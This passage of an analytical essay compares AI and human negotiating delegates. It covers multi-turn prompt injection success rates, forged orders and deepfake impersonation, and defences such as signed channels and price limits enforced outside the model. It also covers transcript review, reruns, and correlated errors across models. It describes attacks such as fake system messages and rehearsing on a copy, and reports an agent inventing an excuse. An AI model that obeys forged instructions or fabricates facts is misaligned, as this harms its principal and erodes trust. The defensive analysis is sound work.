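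An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who only repeats attempts. Cisco tested 15 models with single requests and with conversations in which the attacker adapted. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that success rates were higher in the conversations, rising from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The rates fell for three Amazon models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) lists role-play, rewording a refused request and gradual escalation among the methods. These are closer to talking a model out of its safety rules than to forging an order from its principal, but a long negotiation gives a counterparty the same opportunity to adapt.

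The principal can reduce the number of attempts by ending the talks, or calling in a person, as soon as it detects one. Let $d$ be the chance of detecting a failed attempt. Even if the counterparty is willing to go on forever, its chance of succeeding before detection is

$$P = \frac{s}{s+d-sd},$$

again treating attempts as independent. With $s$ = 0.2%, detecting half of the failed attempts keeps $P$ at 0.4%. Detecting only one in twenty lets it rise to about 4%, which is still far below 33%. A delegate that politely ignores a forged order and carries on bargaining throws this advantage away.

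The rule has two weaknesses. It may end talks with an honest counterparty whose message only looked suspicious. And a serious attacker may first practise on its own copy of the model, as GPT-Red practised before attacking the vending machine. The principal would then see only the attempt that works, so it shouldn't be reassured by having seen few attempts.

### Forged letters and false ministers

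A human delegate can easily tell the other side's words from the ministry's because they come from different people. Anyone forging orders therefore has to impersonate the ministry or another official the delegate trusts.

In October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter urging British communists to prepare for revolution. It appeared to come from Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow. British intelligence vouched for the letter, and Foreign Office officials sent a protest to the Soviet representative in London before Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour prime minister and foreign secretary, had given final approval. Labour lost the election, though it would probably have lost anyway, and the new government abandoned the treaties Labour had recently signed with the Soviet Union. Historians now generally think the letter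 was a forgery.

The letter contained false information, not false orders, so it was an attack on judgement. But the officials' mistake was partly about authority. They took MacDonald's corrections to the draft as permission to send it, without ringing him to ask.

Impostors can now copy a face and a voice as well as a signature. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone he believed was Dmytro Kuleba, who had been Ukraine's foreign minister until that month. An email had proposed the call, and the person on screen looked and sounded like Kuleba. The caller then pressed Cardin on politically sensitive subjects, including the coming American election and whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. The questions seemed out of character, so Cardin ended the call. The State Department confirmed that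 the caller wasn't Kuleba.

Cardin detected the fraud from what the caller said, after the email, the face and the voice had failed to make him suspicious. An impostor with better-prepared questions might have fooled him for much longer. If the caller had only wanted a recording of a senator talking to "Kuleba", a few minutes might have been enough.

In June 2025 someone impersonated the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, using AI-generated voice messages and texts. The impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal with a display name that looked like Rubio's official email address, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The State Department warned its embassies in a cable in early July, and American officials said the attempts had failed. Signal's encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, but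 it didn't prevent the impersonation because anyone can choose a display name.

Neither impostor posed as the target's own principal giving orders, except possibly to any American official who might have taken instructions from "Rubio". The cases do show that a forger can now imitate the cues people usually use to recognise each other at a distance. They can't provide a failure rate to compare with the 2.0% for Opus 5 because, as with bribery, only the discovered cases are known. To get a fair human baseline, an organisation would have to send realistic false orders to its own negotiators and count how many obeyed.

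### Checks that work for both

A human delegate's most useful check is to contact the supposed sender through a channel the delegate already had. An ambassador who gets a surprising order by text message can call the ministry on a known number. An AI delegate can do the same if its software sends the question to an address the principal set in advance, never to one supplied in the suspicious message. The check should apply even in emergencies, because a forger could claim an emergency to avoid it.

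An authenticated channel makes the check automatic. The principal digitally signs each instruction with a secret key, and the recipient's software confirms that the instruction was signed with that key and that nobody has altered the text. A counterparty that imitates the principal's style still can't produce a valid signature without the key.

For an AI delegate, ordinary software outside the model has to check whether orders are genuine. If the model itself decides, a forger can simply write that the message is genuine. An ambassador and a minister can agree on a code word in person and keep it to themselves, but a model that has the code word in its prompt might reveal it to anyone who tricks it, as the agents in the MIT contest revealed their offers.

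A signed channel doesn't stop a model from obeying an unsigned message, so the limits on what it can agree to should be enforced outside the model too. Suppose the seller's software refuses any price below 140 unless a signed instruction lowers the limit. The counterparty may still convince the model that its orders are to accept 130, but the software will block the sale. If the seller would have got 150 without the false orders, it can lose at most 10 on price, unless the talks collapse and it loses the whole 50. Human organisations apply the same principle when they require a second signature for deals above a certain amount.

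Limits on price don't protect secrets, and the simplest way to protect them is to tell the delegate less. A government can withhold its final position from its ambassador until the ambassador needs it. Someone using an AI agent can keep their reservation point out of the model's prompt and have separate software judge each offer. The delegate can't leak what it doesn't know, but it may bargain less well because it won't know which concessions are worth pursuing.

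Restricting what the other side can send may also help. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which attackers often hijacked when it worked through a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a tightly constrained coding setting. If a supplier's agent accepts only a price, a quantity and a date, a counterparty has little room to hide an instruction. Treaty negotiators can't work through such a form because they need to argue about wording, but they could use one for the final offer.

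Authentication does not stop a bribed official with the right key from sending the delegate a valid instruction to give in. Requiring two people to sign any change to the mandate makes this harder, whether the delegate is an ambassador or an AI agent.

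## Would the principal notice that its delegate had been exploited?

If a principal discovers before signing that its delegate was exploited, it can still refuse the deal. But it often can't tell from the terms alone. Suppose that in the example sale, negotiations without manipulation end at an average price of 150, with prices typically varying by about 15 either way. About one in eleven of those negotiations would then end at 130 or less, so a seller who gets 130 from a manipulative buyer has no obvious reason to complain.

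A firm that sells to the same buyer ten times can more easily notice that its delegate was exploited, because ten prices averaging 130 would almost never occur by chance. A principal that negotiates only once needs other evidence.

### Worse deals, equally good ratings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small classifieds market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each employee had $100 to spend. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then did all the haggling, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

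Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one version, an all-Opus one, was real, and people later exchanged the goods its agents had traded. Those agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which version was real or how the versions differed until they had completed a survey.

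Stronger agents got better prices. On the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed market and a Haiku agent sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, an Opus agent earned a seller an estimated $2.68 more per item and saved a buyer an estimated $2.45, each roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so the estimates may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities.

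Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction differed by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

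The nearly identical fairness ratings may hide a difference between the models. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a Haiku buyer who overpaid and a Haiku seller who undercharged would pull the average in opposite directions. The rankings don't have this problem, but they come from only 28 people, so the true share who would prefer the Opus results could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. A larger survey might find that some people do notice.

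On the other hand, these participants had a better chance of noticing than most principals do, because they saw the results of all four markets, while an ordinary seller sees one price. Some mistakes are obvious from a single result, as when one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, but a seller who sees only one price has no such clue that it is $3 too low.

### Trading books

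Anthropic published a follow-up, *Project Swap*, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with each other on an open trading floor. The experiment involved 201 people, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish news site Realtid.

Anthropic tested how well the agents knew their principals by having each person rank ten books and comparing that ranking with the agent's. The agents put 61% of pairs in the right order, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it would be a poor basis for negotiating anything important. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, not because they traded badly. Someone who gets a dull book therefore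 can't easily tell whether the agent was out-negotiated or misunderstood their taste.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Agents told to be ruthless did better than agents told to help everyone get a book they liked, but only by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, as Realtid reports. Moving from Haiku to Opus added about 0.12. In the classifieds market, too, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, by contrast, instructions about patience explained most of the variation in the split. A general order to be tough may change an agent's behavior less than specific guidance on how long to wait.

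Both experiments show unequal skill rather than manipulation, so the losses don't count as exploitation. Anthropic also ran the experiments on its own staff with its own models, and it benefits if customers believe that its more expensive model gets better deals. Manipulation could be easier to notice than a lack of skill, because a false claim may remain in the record, or harder, because a manipulator has a reason to make the result look normal.

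The participants' losses were discovered because Anthropic had run the same market more than once. A principal with a human delegate can't rerun the negotiation.

### The diplomat's own report

After human talks, the principal learns much of what happened from the diplomat who negotiated. The diplomat is reporting on his own performance, so he has a reason to present a poor deal as the best available. Even an honest diplomat may not know, or may not mention, what persuaded him.

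Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a randomised trial with other professionals, suggests how this could happen. Fifty analysts did a statistical study with an AI coding agent to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a programme. The work included four choices, each between two reasonable options. A secret coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for, though it wasn't allowed to mislead anyone. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without its influence.

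According to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, 77% of the analysts repeated the AI agent's arguments when explaining their choices afterwards, sometimes word for word, while only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. The others may have known the source without mentioning it, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. The analysts also weren't negotiating. But a diplomat could easily come home with the other side's argument and present it as his own reason for conceding.

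The principal can question a human diplomat and compare his answers with those of the advisers and interpreters who were in the room. A diplomat who lies has to keep his story consistent, and he knows that being caught could end his career. Such questioning often works, but some spies have survived it for years.

The threat to a diplomat's career can also make his principal less likely to learn that he was exploited. Suppose he discovers in March that the market report he relied on in January was a forgery. If he expects his ministry to punish him for believing it, he may keep quiet until it is too late to reopen the deal. A principal that wants to hear about mistakes should probably punish a delegate more severely for hiding a mistake than for making one.

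### What a transcript adds

An AI delegate can leave a complete transcript of the talks. If ordinary software saves every message, the model can't leave out the embarrassing parts. This advantage comes partly from negotiating in writing, since lawyers who bargain by email also leave a transcript. But diplomats also talk over dinner, and nobody has a complete record of those conversations.

The principal can also see from the transcript what the delegate said in its name. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. The invented excuse was harmless there, but an invented fact in treaty talks could embarrass a government, which would want to correct it quickly.

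Someone has to read what the agents produce to notice that one has been exploited. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents will make deals at a scale and speed that people can't directly oversee.

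A company with thousands of supply contracts could read a random sample of the negotiation transcripts. If 2% of the negotiations involved manipulation, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one such case. If the readers recognised it, the company would learn that it had a problem, but most of the affected contracts would remain undiscovered. A government negotiating a single treaty can have several people read the whole transcript.

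Even a careful reader can see what the buyer said but not whether it influenced the delegate. If the delegate is a reasoning model, the principal can save its reasoning too. If the buyer's false market report appears in the reasoning just before a large concession, an investigator has good reason to suspect that the report influenced the concession. But the reasoning may omit what actually influenced the model, since nothing guarantees that the reasoning it generates correctly explains its offer.

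Asking the model about the negotiation the next day is even less useful. Unless someone saved its earlier reasoning, it has to construct an explanation from the same transcript everyone else has.

### Running the negotiation again

A better test is to change the suspicious message and see whether the delegate still concedes. Suppose the buyer's fourth message offered 120 and cited a report of falling prices, which the seller later found to be invented. The seller's investigators could proceed as follows:

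1. They restore the delegate to its position just before that message, with the same version of the model, settings, mandate, documents and earlier messages.
2. They write a replacement message that keeps the offer of 120 and swaps the invented report for an irrelevant remark of similar length.
3. They continue the negotiation many times from the original message and equally often from the replacement. The original needs repeating because a model's replies vary, and the price the seller actually got may have been bad luck.
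4. They compare the average results.

Say 100 runs with the original message end at 132 on average, and 100 with the replacement end at 149. The difference of 17 estimates how much the invented report took from the seller. If prices within each group vary by about 15, the standard error, which measures the chance variation in that difference, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{100}+\frac{15^2}{100}} \approx 2.1.$$

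The true difference is then probably between 13 and 21. With only ten runs of each version, the range would be about 4 to 30, too wide for a good estimate of the loss.

The main difficulty is the counterparty, because the buyer's real fifth message no longer fits the conversation once the delegate replies differently. The investigators can stop at the delegate's next offer, which needs no buyer, but a delegate that concedes 10 immediately might have won it back later. To get a final price, they need a substitute buyer, probably another language model, whose bargaining will partly determine the result. A program with a fixed schedule of concessions, like the one in Liu's tests, is more controlled but less like a real buyer. Anthropic could re-run whole markets because it controlled every agent in them, but a government will rarely have a copy of the other side's delegate, let alone its private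 instructions.

The investigators also need to know which message to change. If they tested each of 40 messages at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about two false alarms even if no message had any effect. A counterparty that gradually builds a false picture may escape this test, because removing one message leaves the rest of the picture intact. The investigators could replace all the suspect messages at once, but then they would have to invent more of the conversation.

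A large difference isn't proof of misconduct either. An accurate report of falling prices should also lower the negotiated price, so someone still has to show that the report was false. If an attacker had tampered with the model's training to make it favor the buyer, that would affect both sets of runs and might not show up in the comparison. The seller would have to try the same case on a model from an unrelated developer to check for this.

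Reruns also depend on the model still being available. Developers replace models often, while a treaty may last for decades, so a government should secure a copy or a guarantee of access before the talks begin. It should also do the first reruns before consenting to the text, when the results can still change its decision.

Investigators can't repeat the talks with the same diplomat, because he remembers how they ended. They could give the case to 40 of his colleagues and show the false report to half of them, but this would be slow and expensive. It would also measure how his colleagues respond on average, not what moved him.

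### Who answers for a bad deal?

A diplomat who betrays his country can lose his job and go to prison, as Rocha did. One who was gullible may lose a promotion or be recalled. Lawyers and brokers can lose their licences, and clients can sue them and may recover some of the money.

An AI model can't pay compensation or be imprisoned. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that doesn't repay the principal. The principal will probably bear the loss first, because it authorised the delegate. It can then try to recover the money from the counterparty, the firm that set up the delegate or the model's developer, but the firm may blame the model and the developer may blame the firm's prompt.

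Transcripts and reruns would help settle whether the prompt's writer or the model's developer is to blame. The writer has a good defence if the prompt clearly prohibited any price below 140 and the model agreed to 130 after reading a forged order, while the developer has one if the prompt said to close a deal at any price.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf didn't exist yet. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) reported that the company was asking lawyers for help. The article relied on two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

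According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers fight for a client while still respecting a fair outcome. It was also considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", a word Realtid relays. Another idea was a signed document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which would make later investigations easier by showing everyone what the delegate had been authorised to do.

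A standard of fairness towards the other side could make exploitation harder to detect. NDTV Profit reports that in the book market, cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their principal liked less so that everyone would get one. A principal who saw only the result might suspect that another agent had tricked its delegate, even though the delegate was following its instructions. If a developer builds such a standard into its models, principals need to know about it before they appoint one of those models.

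The Project Swap report also compares AI agents with human brokers, according to Realtid. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, as well as a test of whether an agent has understood its client. An exam could screen out incompetent agents, but the attacks on Go programs suggest that passing it would be weak evidence that an agent could resist a tailored attack. A best-price rule works for shares because investigators can look up what other buyers were paying at the time, but a treaty has no market price to check against.

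Even a clear rule needs someone to enforce it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether a person harmed by dealings among many agents could reach anyone with the authority to fix it. He thinks a few platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly, while nobody can settle disputes between them. States have the law of treaties, under which fraud can invalidate consent, but its drafters had human negotiators in mind. Nobody has tested how it would apply to a state whose AI delegate obeyed a forged order.

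A government can avoid some of this uncertainty by making a named official responsible for the AI delegate's deal, with the power to refuse it. The official should read the transcript. Relying on the delegate's summary would be risky, because the analysts readily adopted their agent's arguments.

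## Are AI weaknesses worse in kind, or only different?

Many AI weaknesses differ from human ones only in size. An insulted model and a diplomat with wounded pride both lose part of the surplus, and a principal who knew both losses could compare them. A weakness is different in kind if comparing losses this way would not capture it. The weaknesses usually said to be different in kind arise because anyone with access to a model can run as many copies as they like. The copies all share the model's flaws, and a counterparty can practise on one in private before the talks begin.

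### A hundred delegates

If a principal appoints 100 delegates to negotiate 100 separate deals, and each delegate independently has a 2% chance of failing, we should expect two failures on average. The chance of at least one failure is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The chance that all of them fail is $0.02^{100}$, which is negligible.

Now suppose that all 100 run on one model with a single flaw, and there is a 1% chance that something triggers it. The expected number of failures is only one, half as many as before, but if the flaw is triggered, every delegate fails and all 100 deals are lost.

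If losses simply add up, the copies with a shared flaw are the better choice. With a loss of 20 per failure, the independent delegates lose 40 on average and the copies lose 20. A firm with many small supply contracts should prefer the copies, as long as it could survive a year in which the copies all fail together.

A principal that can recover from nine failures but not from ten should prefer the independent delegates, whose chance of ten or more failures is about 1 in 29,000, against 1 in 100 for the copies. Let $L$ be the loss from one failure and $D$ the extra harm if ten or more deals fail together. The independent delegates lose about $2L$ on average and the copies lose $L + 0.01D$, so the copies are worse once $D$ is greater than $100L$, the loss from 100 ordinary failures. A firm buying office supplies is unlikely to face that much extra harm, but a people that could permanently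 lose its self-government easily could.

Sharing a flaw can even be safer when a single failure would be disastrous. If all 100 delegates know the same secret, the probability that at least one of them leaks it is 87% for independent delegates and 1% for copies.

The 1% figure applies only if the flaw is triggered by accident. A counterparty that knows about the flaw will trigger it on purpose, so the relevant figure is the chance that some counterparty finds it. Finding the flaw is also more valuable when it works in 100 negotiations. Liang and Xu make a similar point about procurement, where automated bargaining spreads both gains and systematic errors across many transactions.

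### Do people share flaws too?

Human delegates aren't fully independent either. A foreign ministry hires people with similar educations and gives them the same briefing, so one forged report in the briefing could mislead them all. Biases such as anchoring also push most people in the same direction.

Models may have learned some of their shared errors from people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from different companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated strongly with one another (0.77). The models also tended to forecast too high or too low on the same topics as human forecasters did before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87). But the comparison with humans covered only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in a smaller set of later questions.

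People and models both share errors, but models seem to be more alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a disease and so on. In one version any valid answer was accepted, and in another they had to avoid matching an unseen partner's answer.

| Pair | Same answer when any would do | Same answer when told to differ |
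|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |

The results suggest that a counterparty who has seen one AI delegate's fallback proposal is more likely to guess another's, although the models were naming cities rather than bargaining. Models that reason before answering were better at avoiding a match.

### Would different models help?

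A principal could reduce the danger of a shared flaw by running its delegates on models from several developers. This helps less than one would expect from the number of developers, because their models tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so a principal who picks the best model from each developer may be picking the models whose errors are most alike.

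Later studies found similar patterns on tasks closer to a delegate's work. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates, which a delegate might need when valuing something without a market price. Thirty estimates from different small models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

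Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, explains how to calculate such a figure. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\phi$, their votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The three most similar pairs each came from two different developers.

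Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. This comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make counts as a correct answer. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), an older study of image recognition, also found that neural networks shared more errors with each other than people did, though people shared many.

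Different models still help somewhat. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, describe each model's judgement with a hidden score,

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $W$ is the part that all the models share and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part specific to model $i$. At $\rho = 0$ the models err independently, and at $\rho = 1$ they all err together. In tests of fact-checking, mathematics, code review and truthfulness, Li and Hai found an average $\rho$ of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. For repeated runs of the same model, the median was 1.

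Now suppose that a second model has to approve a delegate's deal, that each of the two fails 2% of the time, and that an exploited deal gets through only if both fail. Li and Hai's formula gives the following chances:

| The two models | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Fully independent ($\rho = 0$) | 0.04% |
| From different families ($\rho = 0.6$) | about 0.5% |
| Behave identically ($\rho = 1$) | 2% |

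In this example, a checker from another family cuts the chance of a joint failure to about a quarter of what it would be with a copy, but that is still around 12 times as high as with full independence. More checkers won't remove the rest. If a model is right with probability $p$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the panel grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.6, even an enormous panel will be wrong about 14% of the time.

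These studies measured ordinary mistakes on set questions, not losses to a manipulative counterparty. The correlation could be lower for attacks, since some models in the injection tests were about ten times as easy to hijack as others, or higher, because a counterparty can search for an attack that works on several models. The models in these studies worked separately, whereas delegates that talk to each other may become more alike. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews studies in which interaction between AI agents reduced their diversity.

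Variety may also come from the principals' instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had some people write instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used car, while others negotiated the same sale themselves. The AI agents' results, if anything, varied more than the people's, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions.

Varied prices don't rule out a shared flaw, though. In the MIT contest, a fake system message worked on agents that ran on the same model but had prompts written by different people. Different instructions may keep agents from sharing a bargaining habit but still leave them open to a message that overrides those instructions.

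### Can a better delegate make everyone worse off?

The danger discussed so far is that a shared flaw makes many delegates fail together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even under normal conditions, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own evaluators or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the candidate ranked second on the same list. Its own evaluators might have spotted an excellent candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

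The result requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use, whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better on average if neither used it. This isn't true of every more accurate algorithm, because an almost perfect one would help both firms.

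The same thing could happen to two firms whose delegates choose between suppliers, but it is less relevant when two sides divide a fixed surplus. The harm may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Principals that face the same counterparty can also lose a check on each other's mistakes if they share a delegate. Suppose ten small states negotiate separately with one large state, which offers them all the same misleading clause. If one delegate refuses it, the other nine states have a reason to look again. But if all ten delegates run on one model and accept the clause, the states may take the matching decisions as evidence that it is safe.

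### Practising on a copy

A counterparty that wants to rehearse against a human diplomat has to use a stand-in, perhaps a former colleague who knows the diplomat's habits. The stand-in may react differently, and each attempt on the real diplomat may put them on guard. A copy of an AI delegate reacts like the delegate to the extent that the model, prompt and software are the same, and the counterparty can reset it after every attempt. The attackers who beat KataGo had this kind of access to it.

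Suppose that one in every 1,000 manipulative messages makes the delegate give way. A counterparty that sends 20 such messages during the talks has a 2% chance of success, and the principal may notice the failures. If it first tries 3,000 messages on a copy, it has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and then it needs to send only that one. Even if what works on the copy works on the real delegate only half the time, the counterparty succeeds in almost half of all cases. (These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which probably makes practice look too effective.)

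A principal can make it harder for opponents to practise against its AI delegate by keeping the prompt secret, using a version of the model that the public can't access, and changing it shortly before the talks. But hiding the exact model may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that their program also beat other superhuman Go programs without having practised against them. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained against one model also did better against GPT-5.4 than GPT-5.4 itself did as the buyer. Restricting access can also keep out friendly testers, and the developer, its home government or a thief might still have a copy.

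The principal can rehearse too. In the used-car experiment, Imas and colleagues let people simulate negotiations as often as they wanted before submitting their instructions. A government could test its delegate against thousands of hostile opponents before appointing it, which would be impossible with an ambassador. Still, the principal has to find every serious flaw, because the counterparty needs only one. The counterparty may also be able to practise on the finished version after the principal has stopped testing.

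### One repair for every copy

A developer can fix a flaw in a model once and send the correction to every copy. People are harder to correct. Warning them about self-serving bias, for example, does little to reduce it.

A large weakness that a developer fixes can cause a smaller total loss than a minor one that persists. Suppose an AI delegate loses 20 units in every negotiation because of a flaw that its developer fixes after the fiftieth. The total loss is 1,000 units. A human delegate who loses only 5 units each time because of a lasting bias loses 5,000 over 1,000 negotiations.

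Somebody has to notice the flaw first, and the repair has to work. After KataGo's first repair, attackers found the ring trick, though the repair did seem to make attacks need more computing power. The ring attack took up to 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, about a hundred times as much as the first attack. A bad update could also give every copy a new flaw on the same day, so it may be wise to update only some delegates at first.

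For a single permanent treaty, the repair probably comes too late. It protects the next principal.

### Agreements that can't be undone

When an agreement is permanent, an AI delegate that is harder to exploit than a human may still not be good enough. Let $G$ be what the principal gains from a sound agreement, $D$ what it loses if the counterparty exploits the delegate, and $p$ the chance of that happening. Signing is better on average than keeping things as they are only if

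$$(1-p)G > pD, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{G}{G+D}.$$

Suppose a sound agreement is worth 100 to the principal, but an exploited one causes a permanent loss of 1,000. Signing is then worthwhile only if $p$, the probability of exploitation, is below about 9%. If the counterparty would succeed against a human delegation 15% of the time and against an AI delegate 10% of the time, the AI is clearly the better delegate, but signing would still lose 10 on average. The principal should leave things as they are for now, if it can.

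If the agreement takes effect in ten equal stages and the principal can stop it after the second, the principal loses only 200 if the agreement is exploited. The limit on $p$ rises to 33%, and either delegate would be acceptable. Making the deal easier to undo can therefore help the principal more than choosing the better delegate. A principal that couldn't survive the loss should set a lower limit on $p$ than these averages suggest.

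The actual $p$ may also be higher than any laboratory test indicates. A counterparty could justify spending up to $1 billion on an attack with a 50% chance of gaining it an extra $2 billion. Experimenters usually work with volunteers, students or modest prizes. Even a public contest with hundreds of thousands of attempts doesn't show what a state could achieve with years of preparation and a stolen copy of the model.

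The same objection applies to human delegates. A state with $1 billion to spend could study an ambassador's debts, friendships and family, approach several members of the delegation and use AI to write every message. The experiments on human bias don't include that kind of effort either. A principal can't assume that human delegates are safe just because humans have negotiated treaties for centuries.

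Charles II's secret Treaty of Dover with France was at least reversible, because Parliament could stop paying for the war. If the treaty had transferred territory or power that England couldn't take back, Parliament's refusal might have come too late.

### Which differences are differences in kind?

Attacks on AI delegates may be cheaper and faster than attacks on human delegates, but that is a difference in degree. AI has also made human delegates cheaper to attack, because it can imitate a minister's voice or write persuasive messages. A principal can remove much of the speed advantage by accepting only one message a day.

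Shared flaws also seem to be mostly a matter of degree. People have some flaws in common, different models have more, and copies of the same model have the most. But a large enough difference can change which system is better, as it does for the principal that can't recover from ten failures.

The strongest argument that AI weaknesses are worse in kind is that a counterparty can test an attack on a copy of a delegate and then reuse it on others. If a message works on the copy, the counterparty can be fairly confident, before any talks begin, that it will work on every delegate with the same model and setup, whereas a spy who has corrupted one diplomat still doesn't know whether the same approach will work on the next. The counterparty can also use the message on all of those delegates at once, before the first victim has warned the others. Years without an incident would be weak evidence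 of safety, because the counterparty may have been saving the attack for an important agreement.

The strongest argument that AI weaknesses are only different is that this danger depends on the principal's choices. The principal can use a private model, avoid giving every delegate the same one, and give someone else the power to sign. Human delegates also have weaknesses with no close AI equivalent. A principal can't test how an ambassador would respond to a threat against his family and then reset him, or remove a secret loyalty with an update.

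For routine contracts, the second argument seems stronger, because price limits keep each loss small and the developer can repair flaws between deals. For a permanent agreement, the most serious disadvantage of an AI delegate seems to me to be that the counterparty may be able to practise on an exact copy, though this is much less serious if the principal can keep the model out of the counterparty's hands. Shared flaws matter less when there is only one delegate, unless the principal relies on a similar model to check the deal.
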